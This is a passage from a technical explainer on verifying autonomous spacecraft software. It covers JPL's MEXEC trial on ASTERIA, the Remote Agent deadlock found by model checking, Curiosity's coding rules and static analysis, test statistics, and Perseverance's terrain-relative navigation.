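With $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.01$ and 100 good sols, the formula gives about 0.96. A team that began at 0.5 would reach only 0.73, so after 100 sols much of the confidence still comes from the assurance case rather than the operating record. The formula also treats sols as independent, but 100 mild nights are weak evidence of how the rover will handle the first cold one. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate such measures to create an illusion of rigour. The result is only as reliable as the judgement behind $p$, and that judgement is the source of the bias.

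### The ASTERIA trial

JPL tried an assurance case and STPA together on ASTERIA, a small satellite it had developed with MIT to measure the brightness of stars precisely. The satellite left the International Space Station in November 2017 and completed its 90-day main mission. JPL then kept it running as a "testbed in the sky" for new software (Troesch, Mirza and colleagues, 2020, *MEXEC*).

MEXEC (Multi-mission EXECutive) combines a planner with an executive. Operators send it a network of tasks instead of a timed list of commands. Each task contains a command, the conditions that must hold before, during or after it, and its expected effects. The planner projects the effects forward to find times when the tasks will not conflict, and the executive checks the conditions again as it runs each task. The onboard planner for Perseverance uses the same projection library.

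In *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, Smith, Feather and colleagues (2020) used an assurance case to decide where to focus their scrutiny. A poster on the same project, *A Formal Model for Assurance Case Development and Efficient Testing* (Smith, Feather and Huntsberger, 2019), divides the claim that MEXEC would run safely into two parts. The first was that MEXEC would not corrupt the satellite's software or data, which JPL's standard checks already handled well. The second was that MEXEC would interact safely with the operators and the existing flight software. To support the second part, the team had to show that it had identified all the plausible interaction hazards and that the interactions were safe from each of them.

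The analysts used STPA to identify hazards. They drew the chain of control from the operator through the planner to the flight software and back, and went through 26 potential interactions, asking whether each action could be wrong or missing, or could start or end at the wrong time. In one, an operator writes a task network that MEXEC could carry out in an unsafe way, and the safeguard is to check for unsafe paths before uploading it. To show that the safeguards worked, the analysts used high-throughput testing, which covers a chosen set of input combinations with relatively few tests. Smith and colleagues report that it gave them efficient test suites, but they don't say in their poster how many tests they ran or whether any failed.

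The analysis took little of the developers' time. They attended six one-hour meetings over about three months, and between meetings the analysts read the documentation and prepared the next part. The team also automated turning the STPA table into elements of the assurance case.

The analysis confirmed that the known hazards had safeguards and found that one safeguard needed particular care in its implementation. It also identified potential hazards that would arise only if later experiments used MEXEC's more sophisticated abilities. Smith and colleagues judged these results useful to the developers but could not persuade them to present an assurance case at their reviews. They attributed this to reluctance to depart from JPL's usual style of review when an autonomy experiment was already unfamiliar. MEXEC was uploaded to the satellite on the basis of JPL's normal software certification.

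It is hard to tell from this study whether the approach finds faults that other methods miss. The study assessed whether the approach was applicable, understandable, affordable and useful. The approach's developers judged it useful themselves, and that criterion did not require them to compare it with a fault tree or an ordinary design review.

Testbed runs revealed at least one serious interaction problem. When a MEXEC task started one of ASTERIA's standard command sequences, the flight software reported completion as soon as the sequence began, so MEXEC could start the next task while the first was still running. Nobody had documented how long the commands took, so the engineers had inferred the durations from the gaps in old sequences, and some were wrong. They added a condition that no task could start while a standard sequence was running. STPA is designed to identify badly timed commands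 like this, and the analysts may well have had it in their table, but Troesch and colleagues mention only the testbed runs.

### What flew, and what did not

MEXEC ran on ASTERIA from 4 to 20 September 2019, and the satellite observed the star HD219134, New York City, the Moon and the asteroid Vesta. JPL's *Arcsecond Space Telescope Enabling Research in Astrophysics (Extended)* reports that all the task networks executed as expected. Troesch and colleagues say the same "with some caveats". For example, the planner and executive rounded the time down to whole seconds, and tasks occasionally started a second late.

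The experiment was meant to reproduce what ASTERIA's ordinary sequences already did, so the engineers numbered the tasks and made MEXEC run them in order. MEXEC had only 2 megabytes of memory, enough for about 100 tasks, while a normal sequence could have thousands of commands, so many tasks just started a ready-made sequence. If anything unexpected happened, fault protection would clear the remaining tasks and stop MEXEC. The shutdown order needed careful design, because if fault protection stopped the planner first, the executive could in theory load another task network and restart the planner. The flight is good evidence that MEXEC could work with an existing spacecraft's software, but it provides very little evidence about how well MEXEC makes decisions.

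A second flight experiment would have tested that, but the team lost contact with ASTERIA three months before its mission was due to end and had to use the testbed. The satellite had still been running other experiments in November, so the loss has no obvious connection with MEXEC. The new task was to manage the momentum that builds up in the wheels that turn the satellite. If too much builds up, the satellite can no longer control where it points. ASTERIA's fault protection dealt with this by entering safe mode and resetting, which lost the upcoming observations. Four times in the test, MEXEC shed the momentum before it reached that limit and then resumed observing. The momentum happened to cross MEXEC's own threshold between tasks, so the test did not show how well MEXEC would cut an observation short.

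Later in 2020, Troesch, Mirza and colleagues, in *Task-Based Commanding*, injected three pointing faults into a simulation on a desktop computer. One occurred while the satellite was taking a picture for navigation, and MEXEC stopped the task and skipped the analysis that would have used the picture. The other two cleared before they mattered, and MEXEC carried on. These tests are closer to the work a planner is meant to do, but the team chose the faults and already knew the right responses.

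### Letting software look for the gaps

On ASTERIA, people had to find the interactions by hand. JPL's later research puts more of the system into models that software can search. Feather, Havelund and colleagues (2022), in *Assurance of Resilient Autonomy*, had MEXEC direct the survey of a small asteroid-like body before a landing. They wrote the tasks in several styles, including a fixed schedule and a loop. In parallel, Elaasar, Rouquette and colleagues (2022), in *Using Digital Twin for V&V of Autonomous Systems*, built a simulated spacecraft in which MEXEC chose the activities and a lower layer of software carried them out. They also formally modeled the spacecraft's parts and how those parts affect one another.

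By 2023 this had become *Autonomica*, in which engineers can query the model for omissions. One query in Elaasar and colleagues' slides finds any physical state that the software controls without estimating it, and another finds resources that no task affects. On the hypothetical rover, the first would flag a design that switched heaters on and off without estimating temperature. It would not detect that the heater figure was wrong for winter, because nothing would be missing from the model.

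*Architecting and Verifying Autonomous Systems using Digital Twins* (Elaasar, Rouquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a related project that has a better chance of catching that problem. It uses "assume-guarantee contracts", in which one part of a system promises a result as long as the others keep within stated limits. Its example calculates a range, rather than a single value, for a spacecraft's battery charge during a series of course corrections. The same calculation would have revealed the rover's problem before launch, but only if the engineers had known that the heaters could draw 18 watts. Entering 10 to 18 watts instead of 10 would have given a lowest charge of 298 to 410 Wh.

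The 2024 results are mainly about testing. Elaasar and colleagues built an engine that generates tests and uses monitors to interpret the outcomes. They applied it to a prototype of the rover for Endurance, a proposed lunar mission. One monitor followed each drive and recorded whether it finished or ended in an emergency stop. The engine can search for cases that make the system fail, or for ranges of conditions in which it does not fail. Searching for those ranges may be more useful for an assurance case, because it helps define the conditions under which a claim holds. The project also led to bug fixes and new features in MEXEC, although readers can't tell from the published summary how many bugs there were or whether ordinary testing would have found them.

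In a 2024 field campaign, JPL ran MEXEC on a test rover called ATHENA, together with software for driving and communication. By then, MEXEC could interrupt a drive to send urgent data to Earth and then resume driving. However, five years after MEXEC flew on ASTERIA, the project's summary, *Autonomous Systems Development for Decadal Mission Applications*, described the risk of introducing autonomy into missions as "too high" and referred to "a general lack of readiness for flight".

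## Mathematical analysis and proof

Part of the evidence in the rover's battery case came from model checking, which automatically searches every reachable state of a model for one that breaks a stated property. Model checking is one of several formal methods, which use mathematics or exhaustive search to establish that software has a particular property. Testing shows how software behaves only on the inputs that testers choose. A formal analysis can cover every input and every timing, but only if engineers can describe both the software and the property precisely.

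In theorem proving, engineers state the property as a theorem about the program and prove it step by step, usually with a tool that finds or checks the steps. A proof can cover infinitely many cases, which a plain search cannot, but it generally takes more skill and time. Static analysis takes much less effort. A tool scans the program's text without running it and reports constructions that tend to cause trouble, such as using a variable before giving it a value.

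Properties for model checking often take the form

$$\Box(p \rightarrow \Diamond q),$$

where $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". If $p$ is "the electronics are too cold" and $q$ is "the heater is on", the formula means that whenever the electronics get too cold, the heater eventually comes on. It sets no deadline, so a rover whose heater came on a week after its electronics froze would still satisfy it.

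### Two tasks and a flag

A rover's computer runs many tasks at once and switches between them at moments programmers do not control. Suppose a camera task photographs the ground ahead, and a drive task uses each picture to move forward a little. The two tasks share a flag that starts at 0.

- The camera task takes a picture. In a single step, it then sets the flag to 1 and sends a wake-up signal. After that, it waits for the flag to return to 0.
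- The drive task looks at the flag. If the flag is 1, the task drives and resets the flag to 0. If it is 0, the task goes to sleep until a wake-up signal arrives, and then drives and resets the flag.

A wake-up signal has no effect on a task that is still awake. The steps can happen in three orders:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| The camera task sets the flag, the drive task looks, the drive task acts | The drive task finds a 1 and drives |
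| The drive task looks, the drive task goes to sleep, the camera task sets the flag | The signal wakes the drive task, which drives |
| The drive task looks, the camera task sets the flag, the drive task goes to sleep | The signal comes too early to wake anything, and both tasks wait for ever |

The third result is a deadlock. Both tasks have followed their instructions, and each is waiting for something that only the other can do. The usual remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code that the computer must not interrupt. If checking the flag and going to sleep are in one critical section, the third order cannot occur.

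Tests can easily miss this mistake. If the gap between looking and sleeping lasts 10 microseconds, and the camera's signal is equally likely to come at any moment in a one-second cycle, the chance of a deadlock is 1 in 100,000 per cycle. A test of 1,000 cycles has about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a rover that drives for 100,000 cycles has a 63% chance of stopping permanently.

A model checker finds the deadlock however unlikely it is. It records each state, meaning the position of each task in its code and the value of the flag, and tries every next step. If it reaches a deadlock, it prints the steps that led there. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three such tasks in about 5.5 trillion, but many of these orders pass through the same states. Each task has eleven possible positions, so three tasks have only 1,331 combinations of positions, multiplied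 by the number of possible values of whatever they share. Each further task multiplies the total by eleven, so engineers have to keep their models small.

### The Remote Agent and its first errors

The Remote Agent experiment, which controlled the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, ran into a deadlock of this kind in flight. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its three main parts. The planner used a model of the spacecraft to turn goals from controllers into tasks. For example, the goal of spending an hour a day on working out the probe's orbit required pictures of asteroids, which required turning the spacecraft to point the camera. The executive broke each task into commands and kept the necessary conditions in place, for instance by checking that the camera stayed on. Livingstone, the diagnosis engine, compared the commands with sensor readings, inferred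 the state of each component, and suggested repairs.

In April and May 1997, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center checked part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the executive's tasks used a shared table to "lock" conditions they depended on, so that one task could not switch off a camera that another was using. A background task slept until something changed, then compared the table with the spacecraft's actual state. If a locked condition no longer held, it interrupted the tasks that relied on it.

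The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp code to a 500-line model with only a few tasks and conditions. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took another week. Individual searches covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and finished within 20 seconds. The researchers checked two properties:

- Every task releases its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it stops.

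The researchers found five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. In one case, the background task could interrupt another task just before that task released a lock, and the lock then remained after the task had ended. In another, the background task checked that nothing had changed and then went to sleep, missing any change that came in between. This is the same error as in the drive task, and the researchers recommended a critical section to fix it. The executive's programmers thought the study had found errors they would probably have missed otherwise.

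Nobody proved that the 500-line model preserved every error in the original code, so it may have omitted some. But all the errors it revealed were real.

### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that it planned its activities on board, replanned when a simulated fault left a camera switch stuck on, and started the ion engine. At around seven the next morning, controllers realised that it had not sent the command to stop the engine. Its executive was stuck, although the probe and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy. The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information and then ended the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives achieved.

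By late that afternoon they had found the cause. One of the executive's tasks had checked for a new event, found none and gone to sleep. A missing critical section in the code had allowed the event to arrive between the check and the sleep. The task that produced those events was waiting for a signal from the sleeping task.

Havelund and colleagues report that the error had not appeared in over 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight testbed. Nicola Muscettola, one of the experiment's developers, told the journalist McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. If those runs had been a fair sample of flight conditions, they would have shown with 95% confidence that the error occurred in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs. But the order in which tasks run depends on details such as what else the computer is doing, and those details differed in flight.

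The team wrote a correction, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. Instead, the team designed a new six-hour scenario and tested it overnight. The scenario ran on Friday 21 May and covered the remaining objectives, including three more simulated failures. During this run, a message about the state of the ion engine never reached the Remote Agent, so the agent's estimate of that state became wrong. The error was harmless, and the experiment achieved all its objectives. McHale puts the two flight periods at 29 and six hours, a total of 35, while Chien gives 48.

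### Could model checking have prevented it?

The Ames researchers spent the weekend after the flight testing whether their tools could have caught the deadlock. They had the executive's code and knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, but had no contact with the people who had diagnosed it. Some of them inspected the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, which they passed to the others without saying where they thought the error was. The second group used Java PathFinder, a tool the researchers had developed after the 1997 study to convert Java programs automatically into SPIN models. By Sunday morning, they had written a simplified version of the code in Java and converted it, and SPIN found the deadlock in the resulting model.

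This is good evidence that model checking can find such an error once somebody knows roughly where to look. It is weaker evidence that model checking would have found the error before the flight, because members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped them narrow the search considerably.

The simplified model also counted events differently from the real program. The executive's counter had no limit, while the model's went 0, 1, 2 and back to 0 to keep the number of states small. After exactly three new events, the model's counter would be back at its earlier value and a task would not detect them, which could not occur in the real software. The researchers were developing a tool to replace such counters with a true-or-false record of whether two counts matched, and to check automatically that the replacement was sound.

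The 1997 study did not cover the code that failed, because the programmers wrote it after the study ended. The study was also meant to evaluate model checking, and the researchers had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive. So the Remote Agent flew with a mistake that its developers had already seen in another part of the program.

Bernard and colleagues concluded that future projects should formally validate the reasoning engines, partly because several missions can share the cost. The planner's search method, the executive's core and the diagnosis engine stay the same from one mission to the next. The spacecraft models change, so each mission would still have to validate its own.

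### Coding rules and static analysis on Curiosity

JPL engineers later used formal methods routinely in developing Curiosity's flight software. In *Mars Code* (2014), Holzmann, who created SPIN and led some of this work, describes three precautions the team added to ordinary testing: coding rules, code reviews with static analysis, and model checking.

The engineers chose the rules by studying software failures on earlier missions. They kept a rule only if it addressed a risk they had seen and a tool could check that programmers followed it. Curiosity's flight software had to obey 31 rules. One required every loop to have a maximum number of repetitions that a tool could verify from the code, so that no loop could run forever. *The Power of 10*, an earlier list of rules by Holzmann, also bans recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions, because simpler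 code is easier to analyse.

Another rule required an assertion density of at least 2%. Assertions are statements that should always be true at a given point in the program, for example that the battery charge is not negative. The finished software reached 2.26%, or roughly one assertion for every 44 lines. Engineers on earlier missions had switched assertions off after testing, but on Curiosity they left them on. If an assertion is false, the vehicle enters a safe state by default.

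Four static analysers scanned all the code every night, and their reports overlapped surprisingly little. Programmers had to respond to every report from the tools and every comment from a colleague. In 145 reviews between 2008 and 2012, they dealt with about 30,000 reports and 10,000 comments, and 84% of these led to a change in the code. The rate was almost the same for both. Programmers disagreed with 12.3% of the reports and comments, and reviewers overruled them in a third of those cases.

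The 84% figure suggests that false alarms were not a great burden. It does not measure how many failures the reviews prevented, because it counts a change that made the code slightly clearer the same as one that would have saved the rover. Static analysers are also better at finding programming mistakes than systems-engineering problems like those that caused most of EO-1's anomalies.

### Model checking on Curiosity

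Curiosity's software ran 120 tasks in parallel. With eleven positions per task, as in the earlier example, there would be about $10^{125}$ combinations, far too many to search. The engineers therefore applied SPIN to selected critical parts, including the file system and the algorithm that decides which of the rover's two computers takes control at startup. The largest of these parts, which managed data, had about 45,000 lines of code. The engineers worked with its designer to reduce it by hand to a model of about 1,600 lines.

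Most of these checks revealed subtle timing errors, which the team could correct before launch. The team rechecked the file system after every change and often caught new mistakes. Such repeated checks would have had a better chance of catching the Remote Agent's error, because they cover changes made after the first check.

Holzmann uses a published algorithm to show how verification has become easier. The algorithm lets several tasks add items to a queue or remove them from either end, and its inventors supplied a four-page summary of a proof that it was correct. A few years later, in a master's thesis project, an attempt to formalise the proof with a theorem prover took several months and revealed that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport later showed that a model checker could find the flaws in less than two days, most of them spent writing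 the model. Holzmann's own tool, which extracts the model from the program, found the error in about 12 seconds, of which the search itself took 0.02 seconds.

The comparison makes the newer tools look somewhat better than they are, because Holzmann already knew that the algorithm was wrong and had to write a small test program that would expose the error. But it shows that much of the work in the Remote Agent study, where modelling took twelve times as much effort as checking, can be avoided for some programs.

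### Proving different parts of a rover

Autonomous rovers can fail in ways other than timing errors. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, also tried to verify a rover's decisions. They took a simulation of Curiosity and added a program to choose its destinations. The rover patrolled between three waypoints, skipping any with dangerous radiation and keeping its arm and mast closed in high wind.

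No single tool suited the whole system, so the researchers used several.

| Part of the system | Method | What they established |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-making program | Model checking of the program itself | After the program orders a move to a waypoint, it eventually believes that the rover is there |
| The link between sensor data and decisions | Theorem proving on a separate, simplified program | The rover takes no action until its wheels, arm and mast are ready, and is never at B while the radiation there is too high |
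| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | Model checking of a model based on the code | Each command reaches the right controller and eventually brings back a result |

A "belief" here is a fact the program has stored about the world. Cardoso and colleagues also added monitors that checked some of the proofs' assumptions while the simulation ran. They considered a direct proof of the C++ and Python code infeasible, and left how to link the separate results for future work.

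An earlier paper from the same research group, *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019), proposes linking such results by writing an assume-guarantee contract in logic for each component, much like the contracts in JPL's digital-twin project. If a rover's mapping software guarantees the height of every rock to within 5 cm, and its driving software works correctly with errors of up to 5 cm, engineers can check the two separately and then combine the results. They can use a different method for each component, including ordinary testing. If they have only tested the mapping software, though, the combined result is no longer a proof, and Farrell and colleagues suggest measuring confidence in the whole system according to the methods used for its parts.

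NASA has applied a similar idea to Gateway, a space station it planned to put in orbit around the Moon. *Formal Guarantees for Autonomous Operation of Human Spacecraft* (Badger, 2023) described an architecture in which the control systems had formally specified contracts of this kind with one another. The formal analysis was still at the planning stage.

### Chien's objections

Few missions have used formal methods as extensively as Curiosity. Chien surveyed the autonomy software that had flown by 2022 and found that testing and reviews made up most of the assurance work in every case. With a few exceptions, the only formal method used was static analysis. For the onboard planner on Perseverance, the only formal methods he lists are static analysers. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, reports that the mission's software developers, including members of the planner's team, also used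 model checking, but does not say whether they applied it to the planner.

Chien does not think testing alone is enough. He cites surveys that found 0.1 defects per thousand lines in the Space Shuttle's released avionics software and 1.4 in a broader range of released software. At those rates, the Perseverance planner's 56,000 lines would contain between 6 and 78 defects. This is a crude estimate, since the rates come from other programs and many defects do no harm, but it helps explain why he would like more mathematical proof. He sees four obstacles to this.

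The first difficulty is specification. To prove that a planner always produces valid plans, engineers need formal descriptions of the planner's model, its algorithm, and what counts as a valid plan. The last two take a great deal of effort to write, are needed mostly for the proof, and may contain mistakes. The second difficulty is representation, because spacecraft planning involves geometry, continuous quantities such as energy, and several time scales, often all at once. The third is tractability, since the number of states tends to grow exponentially. Finally, the work requires unusual expertise. Chien points out that world-class specialists did the model checking for Curiosity.

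Formal-methods researchers had partly answered these objections before Chien published them. A tool can look for deadlocks in almost any program without a detailed specification, and the Remote Agent study found four serious errors by checking only two short properties. Cardoso and colleagues avoided some representation problems by using a different method for each component. Automatic simplification makes more programs practical to check, and Holzmann's model extraction reduces the need for experts.

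These answers are convincing for timing errors but much less so for planning. Engineers can recognise that two tasks are waiting for each other without defining what a rover should achieve in a day. To prove that a planner uses energy sensibly, they would first have to define "sensible", and then model the terrain, the weather and the battery. Many of the reported successes also come from people who built the tools, and they rarely describe cases in which weeks of modelling found nothing.

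Chien agrees that partial searches are useful because they can find errors that tests would miss, even when they cannot prove that none remain. He concludes optimistically, calling formal methods essential for future autonomy. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), speaking for a working group of robotics researchers in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, likewise think that autonomy poses problems for existing verification methods that future research will have to solve. The two sides differ mainly over how much of the work is practical now.

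### What lies outside the model

Even a flawless proof applies only to a model and a stated property. The model can still include events that programmers don't expect. In the Remote Agent study, the model allowed conditions on the spacecraft to change at any moment, which let SPIN find a sequence of events that the programmers had overlooked. A proof about that model would have covered every possible timing of those changes, but not the kinds of events that the researchers had left out of the model.

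A model checker cannot find an error that depends on losing a message, such as the one in the second part of the Remote Agent's flight, if every message in the model arrives. Engineers could easily add lost messages to the model, but only if they thought of them. The Remote Agent team already knew that the system was vulnerable to this error, so a proof would have told them little. They had decided that a remedy, resending the values periodically, was beyond the scope of the experiment.

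The simulated Curiosity shows two further gaps. Cardoso and colleagues assumed that the rover always had enough battery power. A real rover's battery could run flat on the way to waypoint A. The program would then never believe that it had arrived, so the property they proved would be false, although the proof was correct for the model. If the wheels slipped in sand, the property could be true but of little use, because the program could believe that it had reached A while the rover was still several metres away.

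Engineers can also leave out a requirement. None of the properties that Cardoso and colleagues list requires the rover to collect data, so a rover that drove between safe waypoints for years without making an observation would satisfy them all. An engineer watching such a rover on a testbed would probably notice the problem within a day, even if nobody had written a requirement about it.

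## Simulation and ground testing

Tests can reveal bad behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, but they cover only the situations engineers run, and they use a copy that differs from the real vehicle. The value of a test campaign therefore depends on which situations engineers choose, how many they run, and how closely the copy matches the vehicle.

### Test venues

Most autonomy software first runs on an ordinary computer, with models in place of the vehicle and its surroundings. Engineers then replace parts of the simulation with real equipment, which makes the tests more realistic but also slower and more expensive.

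| Venue | What is real | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software-only simulation | The autonomy software, sometimes with the rest of the flight software | The flight computer's speed and timing, and the quirks of real sensors and motors |
| Flight processor with a simulated vehicle | The software and the type of computer that will run it | Real sensors, motors and wiring |
| Hardware in the loop | The computer and some flight units, or close copies of them | Real ground and sunlight, and usually real motion |
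| Field trial | Ground, light and movement | The other world's gravity, air and temperature, and most of the conditions a mission could meet |

JPL's 2024 work on MEXEC used a rover simulation for quick tests, a testbed with a representative processor and radio hardware, and the ATHENA rover in the field.

*Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (Johnson, 2021) describes how the team behind Perseverance's landing camera divided its testing among simulations, hardware testbeds and field tests. The simulations covered the full range of operating conditions and included stress tests. The team used the testbeds for debugging and for running complete landings with the mission's own electronics. In the field, it checked its models against real terrain and lighting and addressed any remaining concerns. The field tests supported the simulations, which could cover far more landings than aircraft flights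 could.

According to Agia and colleagues, detailed spacecraft simulators tend to cover one subsystem, such as power or navigation, and developers have not validated most of the simpler ones with real data. Many spacecraft builders make a detailed model of the whole vehicle during construction, but autonomy developers don't use it. Simulating only one subsystem is a particular problem for onboard planners, because their mistakes often involve several at once, as with the afternoon drive that left too little energy for the rover's heaters.

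### Closing the loop

Autonomous behaviour needs closed-loop tests because recorded data does not respond to the software's actions, so it can hide even simple mistakes. For example, software might steer a hovering lander towards a target. Once a second, it commands a move equal to the offset in its latest picture, but that picture is a second old. If the software is tested on recorded pictures taken 10 m east of the target, it will command a move of 10 m west every time, and a tester will mark every command correct.

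In a closed loop, the lander's position follows

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - x_{k-1},$$

where $x_k$ is its distance east of the target after $k$ seconds. The positions are 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and so on, so the lander swings from side to side for ever. If the software corrects only half the offset each time, the positions are 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25, and the swing dies away. A tester with only the recording would probably prefer the version that never settles, because each of its commands looks more accurate.

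Engineers can test software by replaying recorded data if its output does not affect its later inputs. For example, a program that estimates position from pictures but does not yet steer will receive the same pictures whatever it calculates. Once the vehicle acts on the estimate, engineers need closed-loop tests.

### Choosing the runs

In Monte Carlo testing, a computer draws the conditions of each run, such as wind, sensor noise and thruster errors, at random from distributions that the engineers have chosen. If the distributions are right, the fraction of runs that fail estimates the failure rate. Monte Carlo testing is poor at finding rare failures, such as a deadlock between a rover's camera and drive tasks.

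Engineers can instead choose combinations of parameter values, which makes sense when they suspect that conditions cause trouble together. Suppose a rover's driving software has to cope with high or low sun, flat or steep ground, and new or worn wheels. There are eight combinations, but four runs are enough to include every pair of values:

| Run | Sun | Ground | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Flat | Worn |
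| 2 | Low | Steep | New |
| 3 | High | Flat | New |
| 4 | High | Steep | Worn |

The reduction in runs grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but 15 well-chosen runs can include every pair of values. The ASTERIA team's high-throughput tests relied on the same principle. The four runs above would miss a failure that requires low sun, steep ground and worn wheels all at once. To catch it, engineers must have thought to vary all three parameters and must test every combination of values for any three parameters, which takes more runs.

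Adaptive stress testing searches for failures directly. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as gusts and sensor errors, and uses the results of earlier runs to choose disturbances that bring the vehicle closer to an accident. It also favours disturbances that are likely to occur. If $d_1, \dots, d_T$ are the disturbances in a run and each is independent of the others, the program looks for a run that ends in failure and has the highest possible value of

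$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(d_t).$$

The result is the most probable route to failure that the program can find. Probability matters because engineers learn little from a lander that crashes after ten extreme gusts in a row, but they can fix something if it crashes after two ordinary gusts and a late picture. The fraction of these runs that fail can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because the program selects runs for failing. If it finds no failure, the software may still have one that the search missed.

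### What failure-free runs show

If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean runs, engineers can reject any value of $p$ that would have made such a result less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

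$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 95% confidence, 1,000 runs without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in 1,000 runs raises the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%. If the team then corrects the fault, the earlier runs were of different software, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

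The upper bound on failure probability assumes independent runs. Suppose a team tests driving software 1,000 times without a failure but uses only ten terrain maps, with 100 runs on each. If success depends almost entirely on the map, the team has in effect done ten tests, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 26%.

The runs must also represent the conditions that the vehicle will meet. Suppose 2% of real landings would take place in dust that the simulator leaves out. A thousand clean runs in clear air, or any larger number, would provide no evidence about those landings. If the software failed in every dusty landing, its overall failure rate could be as high as 2.3%, nearly eight times the bound. Untested conditions have contributed to the loss of several landers.

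### Terrain-relative navigation on Mars 2020

Nobody could rehearse Perseverance's whole landing on Earth. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) reports that cliffs, rocks and dune fields from which the rover could not have escaped covered much of its landing site in Jezero Crater. To avoid them, the mission used terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander finds its position by comparing pictures of the ground with a stored map. The Lander Vision System estimated the position, and Safe Target Selection used that estimate to choose where to land.

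The process had six steps:

1. Before launch, engineers made a map of the site's appearance and height, using images from a Mars orbiter. They also marked hazards and safe targets.
2. During the descent, from as high as 4,200 m, the camera took about one picture a second. The initial position estimate could be wrong by 3.2 km.
3. The software picked a few large landmarks in each of the first three pictures, adjusted them for the camera's viewing angle, and searched a wide area of the map for each. It discarded matches that looked wrong and used the rest to remove the initial error.
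4. In later pictures, it looked for up to 150 smaller landmarks, each within a small area around its expected place, and again discarded bad matches.
5. It combined the good matches with motion measurements, which arrived 200 times a second.
6. Safe Target Selection chose the safest target that the lander had enough fuel to reach, and the engines steered towards it.

The fifth step used a Kalman filter, a method of combining a prediction with a measurement in which the more certain of the two gets more weight. Suppose the motion data put a lander 10 m north of its target, with a standard deviation of 3 m, and the picture puts it 4 m north, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The weights are $1/3^2$ and $1/1^2$, so the combined estimate is

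$$\frac{10/9 + 4}{1/9 + 1} = 4.6 \text{ m}.$$

The filter gives the picture nine times as much weight, so a wrong match would cause a large error in the position estimate, and the software has to remove such matches first. If four landmarks each put the lander about 900 m east of its expected position and a fifth puts it 2 km west, the fifth is almost certainly a mistake. This check is weaker when several matches are wrong in the same way, as they might be over rows of similar dunes.

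Johnson gives the limits within which the system had to work, including a tilt of less than 45°, a downward speed of 60 to 115 m/s, a ground slope of less than 15°, a sun between 25° and 55° above the horizon, and enough visible detail on the ground. These limits defined the range of conditions to simulate, and the team's evidence does not cover conditions outside them.

If the system had produced no position, the lander could still have come down using the landing system that had delivered Curiosity, but with no protection from the mapped hazards. A wrong position that passed the checks could have been worse, because it could have steered the lander onto a hazard it would otherwise have missed.

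Two field campaigns tested different aspects of the system. In 2014, a prototype guided Xombie, a small rocket that takes off and lands vertically, to a chosen spot in the Mojave Desert. Johnson said this closed-loop test "eliminated any technical concerns" about flying the system, Aerospace Testing International reports. But the rocket climbed only 325 m, far below the height at which the system would operate on Mars. In the later campaign, a helicopter carried an engineering model over Death Valley. According to NASA, the crew flew planned manoeuvres while the system analysed pictures of the terrain. The pilots did not follow the system's output, but this mattered little because the real lander would be hanging from its parachute at that stage and would not steer by the system's estimate until later.

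In *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*, Chen, Casoliva and colleagues (2021) compare predictions with the landing on 18 February 2021. They used analysis, simulation and hardware tests to estimate the errors in choosing and locating the target, in tracking the lander's position after the vision system's last update, and in steering.

| | Distance from the chosen target |
|---|---|
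| Requirement | 60 m or less |
| Best estimate before landing | 33 m |
| Estimate from flight data after landing | 8.53 m or less |
| Measured from images of the rover | 5 m |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the simulations were faithful. The agreement between 8.53 m and 5 m supports this, because it shows that the models could account for the landing once they had the real flight data. The 33 m estimate is harder to judge. It was conservative for this landing, but a single result cannot show how often a landing would miss by 20 or 40 m. By the formula for clean runs, one success alone bounds the failure rate at only 95%, so nearly all the confidence in the system had to come from the ground campaign.

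### Natural feature tracking on OSIRIS-REx

NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft travelled to the asteroid Bennu to collect a sample by touching the surface for about ten seconds. The project originally planned to guide the descent with a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Lorenz explains in *Lessons Learned from OSIRIS-Rex Autonomous Navigation Using Natural Feature Tracking* that reliability problems during the lidar's development led the project to add a camera-based backup, natural feature tracking (NFT).

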